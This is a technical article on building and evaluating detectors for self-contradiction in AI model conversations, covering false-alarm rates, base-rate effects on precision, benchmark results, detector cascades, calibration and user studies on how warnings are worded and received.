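| **Main gap** | Errors that nothing else in the conversation contradicts | Errors the model repeats | Wrong beliefs that fit together | Errors both models share |
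| **Extra work** | About one judge call per reply | Usually 3 to 20 more answers, plus comparisons | About seven questions per claim, plus the examiner's calls | One more answer per claim, plus a comparison |
| **Delay** | One call | Short if the samples run at the same time | Long, because follow-ups depend on earlier answers | One answer and one comparison |
| **What the user can see** | Two quotations from the conversation | Another answer and how often it appeared | The conflicting answers and the questions | The other model's answer |

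The cost of sampling depends mainly on how long the new answers are. A conversation with 20 replies has about 78 claims, so sampling three more answers per claim produces 234 answers. If each answer takes 100 input tokens and 50 output tokens, they cost about 16 cents in total at gpt-6-sol's list prices, close to the 15 cents for a passive check after every reply. If the model reasons first and uses 1,000 output tokens per answer, the total rises to about $2.40. Turning off reasoning or web search saves money, but then the samples no longer show how consistent the assistant is in the conditions users experience.

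An active check can also introduce errors. In a passive check, the user has already read both statements. In an active check, if the assistant correctly gave a dose of 200 mg and a new sample gives 400 mg, showing both exposes the user to a wrong dose they would not otherwise have seen. A product could say that repeated answers differed without showing the alternatives, but the user would then have less information.

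For most products, it makes sense to run a passive check on every reply and reserve active checks for claims where an error could do serious harm, such as doses. The number of samples can also vary with the question. In a simulation on answers he had already collected, Ding stopped sampling once there was a clear consensus, which reduced the average from 50 samples to about 20 without making the majority answer less accurate.

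## Measuring false alarms and setting the threshold

Lewis and colleagues tested GPT-5 as a plain judge on a set of dialogues, half of which contained a contradiction. It caught 86.8% of the contradictions and flagged 8% of the clean dialogues, so 91.6% of its flags were right. In a product where 1% of conversations contain a contradiction, about 90% of the same judge's flags would be wrong.

| In 10,000 conversations | Base rate 1% | Base rate 5% |
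|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a contradiction | 100 | 500 |
| Contradictions caught | 87 | 434 |
| Clean conversations flagged | 792 | 760 |
| Precision | 10% | 36% |

The 1% rate is an assumption. It is close to the rate Ren and colleagues found in short conversations from 2023, but a given product's rate could be several times higher or lower.

With b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is

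precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f).

Solving it for f gives the false-alarm rate that a target precision p requires:

f = br(1 − p) / (p(1 − b)).

For a precision of 50% at a base rate of 1%, f must be 0.01 × 0.868 / 0.99, or about 0.9%, which is one false alarm in every 114 clean conversations. The judge's rate is nine times higher. A precision of 90% would require f to be about 0.1%.

A small test can't confirm rates this low. If a detector raises no false alarms in n clean conversations, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). To show that the rate is below 0.9%, a builder therefore needs about 340 clean conversations with no false alarms. GPT-5 flagged 20 of the 250 clean conversations in its test, which is compatible with a true rate between 5% and 12%. At a 1% base rate, that puts its precision between 7% and 14%.

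### Precision doesn't carry over

The effect is well known in statistics but can seldom be measured, because nobody knows which detections are false. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) describes a case where this could be checked. Its detector scans the price of stock-index futures for sudden moves and treats each one as a sign of an official economic announcement. Official calendars show which announcements took place.

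Huang and colleagues ran the detector on three sets of dates. Precision was 100% on the dates of Federal Reserve meetings, when every candidate was a real announcement. It was 91% on first Fridays of the month, when 82% of the candidates were real, and 18.3% on a wider range of business days, when only 10.5% were real. The average of the first two results, 95.5%, would have been a poor estimate of the third.

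The formula above predicted 17.7% for the business days, using a false-alarm rate of 36%. That rate couldn't be measured on the Federal Reserve dates because they included nothing to flag by mistake. A contradiction test made up mostly of real contradictions has a similar weakness, since it includes few cases that could be flagged by mistake.

Huang and colleagues conclude that recall and the false-alarm rate carry over between settings, but precision doesn't. Their counts only partly support this, because recall was 90% on the Federal Reserve dates and about 66% on the business days. A builder should therefore measure both rates again on the product's conversations instead of just changing the base rate in the formula.

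Reporting results separately for different kinds of conversation also helps. Across all three sets of dates, 41% of what the detector flagged was real, but that figure doesn't describe any one of the sets. An average over medical questions and small talk could be just as uninformative.

### How errors add up over a conversation

The 10,000-conversation example assumes one check per conversation. Running the judge after every reply creates many more chances for a false alarm. If each check has a false-alarm rate of 8% and the errors are independent, 57% of clean conversations with ten replies would get at least one false warning.

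Detectors that compare pairs of claims make far more comparisons, so even a tiny error rate matters. Ten replies with four claims each produce 720 pairs across replies. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on each pair, the chance that a clean conversation gets a flag is

1 − 0.999⁷²⁰ ≈ 51%.

To bring this down to 0.9%, the detector could wrongly flag only about one pair in 80,000.

These results depend on the errors being independent, which they probably aren't. If the extractor garbles one claim, that claim may conflict with several others, and a phrase that confuses the classifier once may come up again. The average number of false alarms stays at 0.72 per clean conversation (720 × 0.001) whether or not the errors are independent, but clustering puts them in fewer conversations. If the clean conversations with false alarms average three each, 24% of clean conversations get a flag, compared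 with 72% if none has more than one. A builder can avoid assuming independence by counting how many clean conversations get at least one flag.

Comparing fewer pairs reduces false alarms less than the formula suggests. If each claim is compared with only the five nearest earlier claims, ten replies need at most 176 comparisons. At a false alarm rate of 0.1% per comparison, the chance of at least one false alarm would drop to 16%. But the search keeps the pairs that look most alike, which are the ones detectors get wrong.

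*Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) measured false-alarm rates for software that decides whether two company names belong to the same corporate group. One method, which compares short sequences of letters, made no false matches among random pairs, but its false-alarm rate was 3.2% on pairs that had passed a preliminary filter and 4.6% on pairs that shared a distinctive word. If a contradiction detector behaves similarly, nearly all of its 0.72 expected false alarms could be among the 176 pairs that the search keeps. The search would then save computing time but prevent few false warnings, so the relevant false-alarm rate is the one on the pairs it keeps.

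### Testing whether a system knows when to stay silent

A test of false alarms needs hard negatives, and Panda's TWIST is built around them. One of the systems Panda tested comes from his employer, MindTwin. TWIST also checks draft messages against earlier statements by fictional people, not by an assistant.

Each item pairs a draft message with one of ten long conversations of 369 to 689 messages. The system has to decide whether the draft would contradict any earlier messages and, if so, cite them. In one draft, the sender says the recipient must be all set for next week's marathon, though the recipient has reported a knee injury. In a hard negative, the sender might instead ask whether plans have changed, or acknowledge a break the recipient mentioned.

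GPT-4o wrote about 490 candidate items. Automated checks cut these to 200, which Panda and a second annotator labelled. The two then discussed the doubtful ones and dropped 39, nearly all of them supposed contradictions. That left 161 validated items: 38 contradictions, 61 ordinary consistent drafts and 62 hard negatives.

The table gives all 13 configurations. "Search" means the system retrieves passages related to the draft and passes them to a model. "Key messages only" means the model receives only the messages cited in the answer key. The last column is the share of contradictions that the system flagged with a correct message among its first three citations.

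| What the model reads besides the draft | Model | Contradictions flagged | Ordinary drafts flagged | Hard negatives flagged | Contradictions flagged with correct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | GPT-4o | 71% | 15% | 10% | 0% |
| Nothing | Claude | 34% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Nothing | Gemini | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MindTwin's memory | GPT-4o | 42% | 0% | 2% | 18% |
| Search | GPT-4o | 97% | 23% | 43% | 55% |
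| Search | Claude | 92% | 10% | 26% | 50% |
| Search | Gemini | 76% | 3% | 16% | 45% |
| Full transcript | GPT-4o | 95% | 26% | 63% | 66% |
| Full transcript | Claude | 95% | 5% | 8% | 84% |
| Full transcript | Gemini | 92% | 3% | 10% | 63% |
| Key messages only | GPT-4o | 100% | 25% | 58% | 97% |
| Key messages only | Claude | 100% | 18% | 50% | 100% |
| Key messages only | Gemini | 100% | 7% | 13% | 100% |

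The search baselines caught 76% to 97% of the contradictions but flagged 16% to 43% of the hard negatives. MindTwin's system caught only 42% of the contradictions but correctly left alone 98% to 100% of the harmless drafts (its specificity). Because it had both lower recall and a lower false-alarm rate than every search baseline, a test that measured only one of the two would have ranked it either below or above all of them.

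MindTwin's result also varied between runs because the system extracts facts from the conversation again each time. Over three runs, it caught an average of 39% of the contradictions, with a 95% interval of 19% to 51%. In the run shown in the table, it caught 48% of the contradictions in conversations shorter than 620 messages and 31% in longer ones, though the longer conversations contained only 13 contradictions.

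All three models recognised every contradiction when given only the key messages. Panda takes this as a sign that systems with search miss contradictions mainly because they don't find the right messages. Gemini's results fit that explanation, since its recall rose from 76% with search to 92% with the full transcript.

However, the perfect scores partly reflect how the contradictions were selected. The automated checks kept a contradiction only if a language model could recognise it from the excerpts alone, and the annotators then dropped items whose excerpts weren't enough. These steps had already removed most of the contradictions that a model might have missed under these conditions.

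Claude falsely flagged 50% of the hard negatives when it read only the key messages, but 8% when it read the full transcript. A product that shows a judge only the two suspicious claims may therefore raise many false alarms that the full transcript would have prevented. The full transcript didn't help every model, though. Gemini did about equally well either way, and GPT-4o flagged more than half of the hard negatives in both conditions.

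GPT-4o also flagged 71% of the contradictory drafts without being shown any of the conversation. It must have relied on something in their style, so its recall in the other conditions probably overstates how well it compares statements.

**What the scores imply for a product.** MindTwin's system raised one false alarm on 123 harmless drafts. If a product had the same false-alarm rate and 1% of cases contained a contradiction, about a third of its warnings would be right. But one false alarm in 123 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.02% to 4.4%, so the share of warnings that are right could be anywhere from 9% to 95%. TWIST also has as many hard negatives (harmless drafts that closely resemble contradictions) as ordinary drafts, while most real conversations presumably contain few of them. TWIST is therefore good for comparing systems, but not for predicting what share of a product's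 warnings will be false.

### Choosing when to warn

Even a perfectly measured false-alarm rate doesn't settle where to put the threshold, because that depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a flagged contradiction is real, C_false the cost of a false warning and C_miss the cost of failing to warn about a real contradiction. Warning has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Warning is the cheaper choice when

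p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

For a detector that answers only yes or no, p is simply its precision on the product's conversations.

Suppose an assistant has stated two different starting doses of drug D. A false warning leads to an unnecessary call to a pharmacist, while a missed contradiction could lead to a double dose. If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false warning, the product should warn the user when the chance of a contradiction is above 1/20, or 5%. At a 1% base rate, 10% of the GPT-5 judge's flags are right, so the product should show warnings for them. Out of 100 flags, about 90 would be false and cause 90 units of harm, but the other 10 would prevent 190 units.

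In a casual chat about films, a missed contradiction might leave the user with the wrong release year, while a false warning interrupts the chat and casts doubt on two correct answers. If these errors are about equally harmful, the threshold for warning the user is a 50% chance that the flag is correct. The judge's flags fall far below that threshold, even at a base rate of 5%, so the product should not show warnings.

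C_miss should include only the harm that a warning would prevent. If half of users would ignore the medical warning, the benefit drops from 19 units to 9.5 and the threshold rises to 9.5%, which the judge barely meets. C_false should include any loss of attention to later warnings, so it may grow as false alarms accumulate.

A later check also affects whether false alarms or misses matter more. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) makes this point about factory inspection. If a second inspection will catch missed faults, avoiding false alarms can take priority, but if the item goes straight to the customer, avoiding misses can matter more. An assistant's answer about a dose is closer to the first case if a pharmacist will check it than if the user is about to take the dose.

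At the medical threshold, where precision is 10%, the warning "at least one of these answers is wrong" would be unfounded nine times out of ten, even though acting on the flag is worthwhile. The product can instead ask the user to confirm the dose without claiming an error, or it can run another check first. A second check that the user never sees does much less harm than a false warning, so it makes sense to trigger it at a much lower probability.

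### Removing false alarms before they reach the user

The simplest way to avoid false alarms is to skip replies that contain no factual claims. HaluGate applies a similar filter to queries, and *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) reports that the filter classifies 40% to 60% of them as non-factual in practice.

That figure is evidence that skipping checks lowers cost, but not that it reduces false alarms. If skipping half of the checks also halved the judge's false-alarm rate, precision at a 1% base rate would rise from 10% to 18%. The gain would be smaller if the detector already seldom flags jokes and greetings.

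A filter for authorised revisions can remove real contradictions along with false alarms. Brackin's work on privacy policies includes an accidental test of a similar filter. That filter discards a pair of statements if the company's promise has an exception that seems to cover the conflicting practice.

Brackin added the filter after a panel of three language models had judged 30 of the pairs it would discard. The panel had confirmed 8 of those 30 as contradictions (27%), compared with 25 of the 263 pairs that passed the filter (9.5%). By the panel's verdicts, the discarded pairs were more likely to be contradictions than the ones the filter kept. Thirty pairs is a small sample, and no expert has checked the panel's verdicts, but the result is a good reason to save what a filter removes and have people label some of it. Labeling a few hundred of the pairs that a revision filter suppresses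 should be enough to reveal a serious problem.

In TWIST, GPT-4o raised flags without reading the record. Requiring exact quotations would reject all of these flags, because GPT-4o had nothing to quote. Flags that cite real but irrelevant messages would still pass, and those are common. MindTwin's system correctly flagged 16 contradictions but cited a correct message for only 7 of them. The other 9 warnings would show users quotations that don't show the conflict, so users would reasonably take these warnings for false alarms.

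### Confirming with a second detector

A more powerful approach is to have a second detector check every flag and to show the user only the flags it confirms. The second detector can't recover contradictions that the first one missed, but its task is easier because it only has to judge a specific case instead of searching for problems. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) makes this point about a language model that checks a security scanner's output.

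In Brackin's system, an NLI classifier flagged pairs of statements, and a panel of three language models then decided by majority vote whether each pair was a contradiction. In two collections of policies, the panel confirmed only 32 of 293 pairs and 79 of 663. One rejected pair, with an NLI score of 0.9997, consisted of a promise not to share video data and a statement that the company shares usernames and email addresses with event hosts. All three models noted that these are different kinds of data.

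Both stages probably also missed real contradictions. In an earlier pilot, the panel judged pairs regardless of their NLI score, and 112 of the 126 it confirmed had scores below the flagging threshold. The panel may also be too strict. It dismissed 57 of the 71 pairs that the NLI classifier had flagged in the pilot, though a human reviewer had considered 45 of the 71 genuine. Much of this may be specific to privacy policies, where Brackin looks for statements that mislead together even if both are true. Still, a low confirmation rate doesn't prove that the other flags were false.

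*MAM-AI* (2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs on a phone or tablet. To compare models for it, the project had a specialised detector flag answers that departed from medical guidelines, then had GPT-5 reread every flagged answer and name the problem. For one model with its basic prompt, GPT-5 sorted the flags into 51 contradictions of the guidelines, 28 unsupported additions, 63 omissions and 27 refusals to answer. Omissions and refusals aren't false statements, so more than half of the flags were false alarms for the project's purpose. The project could discard them because GPT-5 had to name each problem rather than only agree or disagree with the flag.

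A second detector is more useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a second judge has the same error rates as the GPT-5 judge and its errors are independent. Both would flag only 0.64% of clean conversations (8% of 8%) and about 75% of contradictions. At a base rate of 1%, requiring both to flag a conversation would raise precision from 10% to 54%.

However, judges' errors are far from independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 test cases. The judges were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If this factor also held for false alarms about contradictions, the two judges would both flag about 4.9% of clean conversations instead of 0.64%, and precision would be only about 13% to 15%.

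Choosing models from different companies may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, and also when they are more accurate. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did. The correlation between errors was more than 0.4 among the leading models, compared with 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. But the small models were right only about 66% of the time, so requiring one to confirm every flag would also discard many real contradictions.

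A cheap detector and an expensive one may also make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared decision models with language models that graded the same work. When the decision model Jev was confident and wrong, the language models gave the same verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. The researchers then simulated passing the decision models' least certain cases to a language model. Even with the best possible thresholds, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. This approach did save money, because the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models.

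Requiring several sources to agree can also make a detector miss too many real errors. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested this on software that searches three sources to find invented citations.

| When the software flags a citation | Invented citations caught | Real citations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any source fails to confirm it | 84% | 73% |
| Fewer than half of the sources confirm it | 42% | 20% |
| No source confirms it | 25% | 5% |

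The strictest rule removed most of the false alarms but also lost 70% of the detections, so it would be a poor choice where misses do serious harm.

Giving the second detector more information, such as the messages around the two claims, seems more promising than asking another model to repeat the same task. An evaluation should measure the share of the first detector's false alarms that the second one rejects. If the second detector rejected 90% of the GPT-5 judge's false alarms and kept 95% of the real contradictions that the judge flagged, precision at a 1% base rate would be 51% and recall would be 82%.

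### Calibrating on the product's own conversations

To apply the cost rule to individual flags, a product has to convert the detector's score into a probability that the contradiction is real, and the two can differ widely. In Brackin's two collections, 562 of the 956 judged pairs had an NLI score above 0.95, but all three models on the panel classified them as not contradictions.

A threshold that works on one dataset may fail on another. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) tested detectors that read a model's internal activity. One was the best at ranking errors above correct text, but its F1 dropped sharply for one of the two models because its threshold didn't suit other datasets. Another had an F1 of zero on one dataset, though it could still partly tell errors from correct text.

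The remedy is to run the detector on the product's own conversations without showing any warnings, group the flags by score, and have people label a random sample from each group. The figures below are invented and assume 10,000 conversations.

| Detector's score | Conversations flagged | Labelled | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 600 | 100 | 3% |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 200 | 100 | 15% |
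| Above 0.95 | 50 | 50 | 60% |

With the casual threshold of 50%, the product should warn only when the score is above 0.95, which gives 50 warnings, 30 of them correct. With the medical threshold of 5%, it should warn from 0.80 upwards, which gives 250 warnings, about 60 of them correct. For medical questions, the builder should label more flags from the lowest group before deciding whether to exclude it. Three of the 100 labelled flags in that group were real contradictions, which is compatible with a true share of anywhere from 1% to 8.5%, a range that includes the 5% threshold. Medical and casual conversations need separate samples because their base rates and typical false alarms may differ.

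Labelling flags as correct or false measures the detector's precision, but not how many contradictions it misses. To estimate that, people also have to read a random sample of unflagged conversations. Once the builder has chosen a threshold, they should test it on a fresh sample, because a threshold that fits one set of examples by luck will do worse on the next.

Hossain and colleagues also recommend keeping a small set of trusted labels to find out which mistakes judges share. Developers of a product with two detectors can use the same labelled conversations to measure how often both flag a conversation that contains no contradiction.

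The builder has to repeat this work whenever the assistant changes, even if the detector stays the same. Suppose a new version contradicts itself in 0.5% of conversations instead of 1%, and the detector's recall and false-alarm rate in each score group don't change. The share of scores above 0.95 that reflect real contradictions would fall from 60% to 43%. The product for casual chats should then stop showing those warnings, because most of them would be false.

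## Wording the warning and testing its effect on users

A warning is useful only if it helps people reject wrong answers without making them reject right ones. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which an assistant's answer contradicted itself and no software warned users about the contradiction.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers each. Each question came with a prepared reply from a fictitious assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some of the wrong replies contradicted themselves. One put more than two-thirds of South America's population in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share only about half.

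Participants agreed with a wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation, they agreed about 73% of the time, so the contradiction did little more than cancel the explanation's persuasive effect.

The study has some limits that matter for a product:

- Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers were inconsistent, and the researchers hadn't planted the contradictions. Some of the difference may come from those three questions.
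- None of the explanations for correct answers was inconsistent, so the study can't show whether contradictions also make people reject right answers.
- Each contradiction lay within a single reply of at most 180 words. In a product, the two statements may be many replies apart.
- Participants had to notice the contradiction themselves. A warning could have a larger effect, or a smaller one if people ignore it.

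Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, filled the second gap. In August 2025, they gave 604 people the same kind of task, but made right answers inconsistent as often as wrong ones.

| | Consistent replies | Inconsistent replies |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the assistant | 85.2% | 62.3% |
| Answered correctly | 45.1% | 44.9% |
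| Confidence in own answer (1 to 7) | 5.24 | 4.68 |
| Rating of the assistant's justification (1 to 7) | 5.42 | 4.20 |
| Wanted to ask a follow-up question | 22% | 43% |
| Time per question | 57 seconds | 77 seconds |

Contradictions made people more doubtful, slower and more curious, but no more accurate. (The main text lists accuracy among the effects of consistency, but the detailed results in the appendix show no difference.) People relied less on both wrong and right answers, and since Theta was right half the time, the two effects cancelled out. Accuracy rose in the earlier study because every inconsistent reply there was wrong.

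This is a serious problem for a detector with many false alarms. At a 1% base rate, the GPT-5 judge from the previous section flags 87 conversations with real contradictions and 792 without any in every 10,000. Suppose a warning lowers acceptance of both right and wrong answers by 13.6 percentage points, the difference that Kim and colleagues found. The warnings would then lead users to reject up to 12 wrong answers and up to 108 right ones that they would otherwise have accepted.

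That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Chen and colleagues' participants read replies that really contradicted themselves, so they had good reason for doubt even when the answer was right. In a false alarm, the two statements are compatible, and a user who can read both may notice this. A user who rejects a right answer may also lose no more than a minute to checking it. But the estimate suggests that a warning should prompt users to check and give them the means to do it, instead of only making them suspicious.

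### Experiments with marked text

No experiment here tested a warning about a detected contradiction. Several tested other warnings about AI answers, and the results are mixed.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), in which 419 people rated the accuracy of genuine, slightly false or very false answers, with or without a warning about possible inaccuracies. The warning helped people detect false content without significantly lowering their ratings of genuine content. It was a general caution, though, so builders can learn little from it about the value of flagging particular statements.

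Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured decisions instead of ratings. Their 400 participants answered reasoning questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o that was often wrong, and answered again. One group saw the plain advice. For the others, the researchers did one of three things:

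- They added the same reminder to verify the information to every piece of advice.
- They highlighted the words to which the model had given a low probability, in red or pink.
- They removed the final answer, so that participants had to work it out from the reasoning.

All three changes tended to reduce reliance on bad advice, but they usually reduced reliance on good advice too. Only the fixed reminder significantly improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad, and only on the law school questions. The highlighting had the least effect on reliance and gave people a worse impression of the advice. That result may have little bearing on contradiction warnings, because an improbable word isn't necessarily false, whereas two incompatible statements give the reader a specific reason for doubt. Still, the fixed reminder did better than the highlighting and needs no detector, so a contradiction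 warning has to outperform the reminder to be worthwhile.

In the largest experiment, marking a chatbot's answer as low-confidence barely lowered how accurate people thought it was. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 US adults one screenshot of an answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Some answers carried a mark of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. A low-confidence mark reduced perceived accuracy from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point scale, and there was no sign that it did so more for wrong answers than for right ones. The effect could well be larger in real use, because participants saw only a screenshot and had nothing to decide, so they had little reason to care about the mark.

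Giving people something to do about a doubtful passage seems to help more than a confidence cue alone. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that links each doubtful passage in a long answer to its context, an explanation of the doubt and possible next steps. In a test where 18 people used both this interface and one with plain confidence cues, *U-Lens* made checking more efficient and less tiring. The sample is small and the tool covers all kinds of doubt, but contradictions were among the problems that readers in the team's earlier interviews noticed unaided. One reader asked why a text said that something had been observed in 1054 and then that it was first detected in 1968.

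Many studies of such markings measure users' trust, which can mislead developers. In *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025), people preferred and trusted a design that colours every phrase by how factual it is, and found the answer easier to check. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) reports that all six ways of displaying factuality scores raised trust on average, although people who initially rated the flawed answer as accurate trusted it less after seeing the scores. Neither result shows that people made better decisions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes earlier work in which confidence scores brought trust closer to the model's real accuracy but didn't make decisions more accurate, because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score.

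### False alarms and unflagged answers

These experiments were too short to show how weeks of false warnings affect users. Bo and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that a permanent disclaimer would lose its effect through alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that keep turning out to be unfounded.

With the GPT-5 judge and a 1% base rate, a user who has five conversations a week would see a warning about every 16 days, but a correct one only about every five months. If warnings are correct independently of each other, about 35% of users would get no correct warnings in their first ten. Those users could reasonably stop reading the warnings.

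False alarms may also reduce trust in the assistant, but there is little evidence on this. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29, who generally thought a low-confidence mark on a right answer would be confusing but acceptable. They objected much more to a high-confidence mark on a wrong answer, and one said they would probably stop using AI. These were reactions to imagined cases, and a false warning that "at least one of these answers is wrong" might annoy people more than a low-confidence mark, which only expresses doubt.

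Warnings may also lead users to trust unflagged answers too much. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring the uncertainty of individual passages, warns that users may assume that unhighlighted text has been checked. A contradiction check would be especially misleading because it misses nearly all errors.

The experiments on this effect come from outside AI chat. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), labels on AI-generated images made people more susceptible to misinformation that used ordinary, unlabelled pictures. The paper notes that an earlier study of labels on headlines found no such spillover, possibly because text and images mislead people differently. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes research in which people also became more sceptical of true claims when the accompanying image carried an AI label.

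*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises related work on warnings about disputed content. When only some items carried a warning, the items without one gained credibility (the implied truth effect), even when researchers explained the labelling policy. So a line such as "This check looks only for contradictions" is worth including, but it may not stop users from trusting unflagged answers more.

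The safest course is to show nothing when the check finds no contradictions. A tick or a "no contradictions found" badge would invite users to assume that the system had already verified the answer, as one of Warren and colleagues' interviewees did with "high confidence". A consistency score would also invite misreading. Interviewees variously took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was right, and the share that came from the cited source.

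### Five ways to respond to a contradiction

Suppose the assistant has again given starting doses of both 200 mg and 400 mg for the invented drug D. The product could respond in any of these ways.

| Response | What the user might see |
|---|---|
| Banner | "Some answers in this conversation may contradict each other. Check anything important." |
| Both statements side by side | "The assistant gave two starting doses for D: '200 mg once a day' and 'the 400 mg starting dose'. At least one is wrong, and both may be. Ask a pharmacist before you take it." |
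| Request to reconcile | A button that reads "Ask the assistant to look up the dose" |
| Silent repair | Only the rewritten reply: "Yes, you can take D an hour before bed." |
| Routing to a person | "A pharmacist is checking this answer before we show it to you." |

A banner is the easiest warning to build, and it works even with a cheap judge that returns only yes or no. But it leaves the user to find the contradiction, which is hard in a long conversation. A user who can't find it learns only to distrust every answer, including many correct ones. After a few false alarms, the banner would also be hard to distinguish from the general disclaimer that many products already display.

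Quoting both statements in the warning lets users judge whether they really conflict. If the assistant gave two different doses, one for an adult and one for a child, users may be able to dismiss the warning at a glance. The main danger is that users will pick the more recent or more plausible answer. The warning should therefore say that both answers may be wrong, avoid ranking them, and suggest a way to check.

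If the detector is often wrong, the warning shouldn't state an error as fact. It can read, "The assistant mentioned both 200 mg and 400 mg as a starting dose. Please confirm the right dose with a pharmacist." This wording is fair as long as the doses are quoted accurately, even if they were for different patients.

A discreet label is probably enough for most topics. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people had a slightly better impression of the chatbot when the confidence mark was a small label than when it was a prominent bubble. The bubble didn't change perceived accuracy any more than the label did. A warning about a dose is a reasonable exception, because the user has to see it before acting.

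Some people already **ask the assistant to reconcile its answers**. Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT, which told one participant that Tesla's first car came out in 2008 and later that it came out in 2006. The participant asked about the individual facts over three more exchanges and reached the right answer. A button could make this easier, and the assistant may be able to explain a false alarm, for example by pointing out that the user had asked about two different conditions.

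The assistant may explain away a real contradiction, and explanations can persuade people even when they are wrong. When there were no sources, participants in the 308-person experiment agreed with 78.2% of Theta's wrong answers if it gave no explanation and 82.8% if it did. Assistants also often abandon correct answers when challenged, so the button shouldn't send "Are you sure?" A better request states both doses neutrally, tells the assistant to search for a reliable source, and allows it to conclude that neither dose is right.

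When answers came without explanations, adding sources reduced participants' agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised their agreement with right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. But participants opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they could, so the reconciled answer should quote the relevant sentence instead of just linking to it.

**A silent repair** is the most comfortable option for the user, and the evidence on trust favours it. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) had 148 people answer questions using AI-written text in which some facts were false. People trusted the text more when the false parts were removed or made vaguer than when they were highlighted, and rated the quality of the answers about as highly. But human annotators had identified the false facts and the researchers checked the rewritten text by hand, so the study doesn't show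 how people would respond to repairs based on a detector that makes mistakes.

Repairing the explanation without correcting the wrong answer removes a useful sign of unreliability. The figures from Kim and colleagues suggest that such a repair would raise acceptance of wrong answers from 69.7% to 83.3%, so people would accept about 14 more of every 100 wrong answers.

A product can reasonably correct a contradiction silently if a reliable source settles it and the user hasn't yet seen either statement. Otherwise, it should show that it changed something. When Do and Geyer asked six people how to display removed text, most preferred "[..]" to no sign. If the contradiction is about a dose, a short note that the assistant gave conflicting figures would be more useful than "[..]".

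**Routing the case to a person** is the only response that involves someone qualified to say which dose is right, and it keeps false alarms away from the user. It is also slow and expensive, and the user has to agree to let another person read the conversation. At a 1% base rate, the GPT-5 judge would send reviewers 879 of every 10,000 conversations. At five minutes each, that is about 73 hours of work, or 50 minutes for every real contradiction. Reviewers who find nothing wrong nine times out of ten may also start to approve cases without reading them. Routing makes sense for a pharmacy or hospital that already employs the reviewers, but makes little sense for a general assistant.

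For most products, the best starting point is a warning that quotes both contradictory statements and has a button that looks up the answer. Quoting the statements gives users something specific to check and makes false alarms easier to recognise. This recommendation is based on loosely related experiments, so builders should test it.

### A randomised trial

The trial should run the detector for at least two groups of users but show the warning to only one. The builder can then compare flagged conversations in which users saw the warning with flagged conversations in which they didn't. The software should assign users, rather than individual conversations, to groups, because someone who has seen a warning may read later answers differently.

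Suppose the warning has the same effect as the contradictions in Kim and colleagues' study, and acceptance of wrong answers falls from p₁ = 83.3% to p₂ = 69.7%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 149

cases, or about 150. Only correctly flagged cases count. At a 1% base rate and a recall of 86.8%, a conversation yields one with a probability of 0.00868, so 300 cases require about 35,000 conversations. If the effect is only half as large, the trial needs about 540 cases per group and 125,000 conversations.

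The trial would be more informative with a third group, whose users see a general reminder to check important information wherever the detector raises a flag. If they do as well as the group that sees the quotations, the quotations add nothing. Three groups of 150 require about 52,000 conversations, and somewhat more if the builder corrects for multiple comparisons. The reminder is also a better control for medical questions, where it would be wrong to let users act on contradictory doses without a warning.

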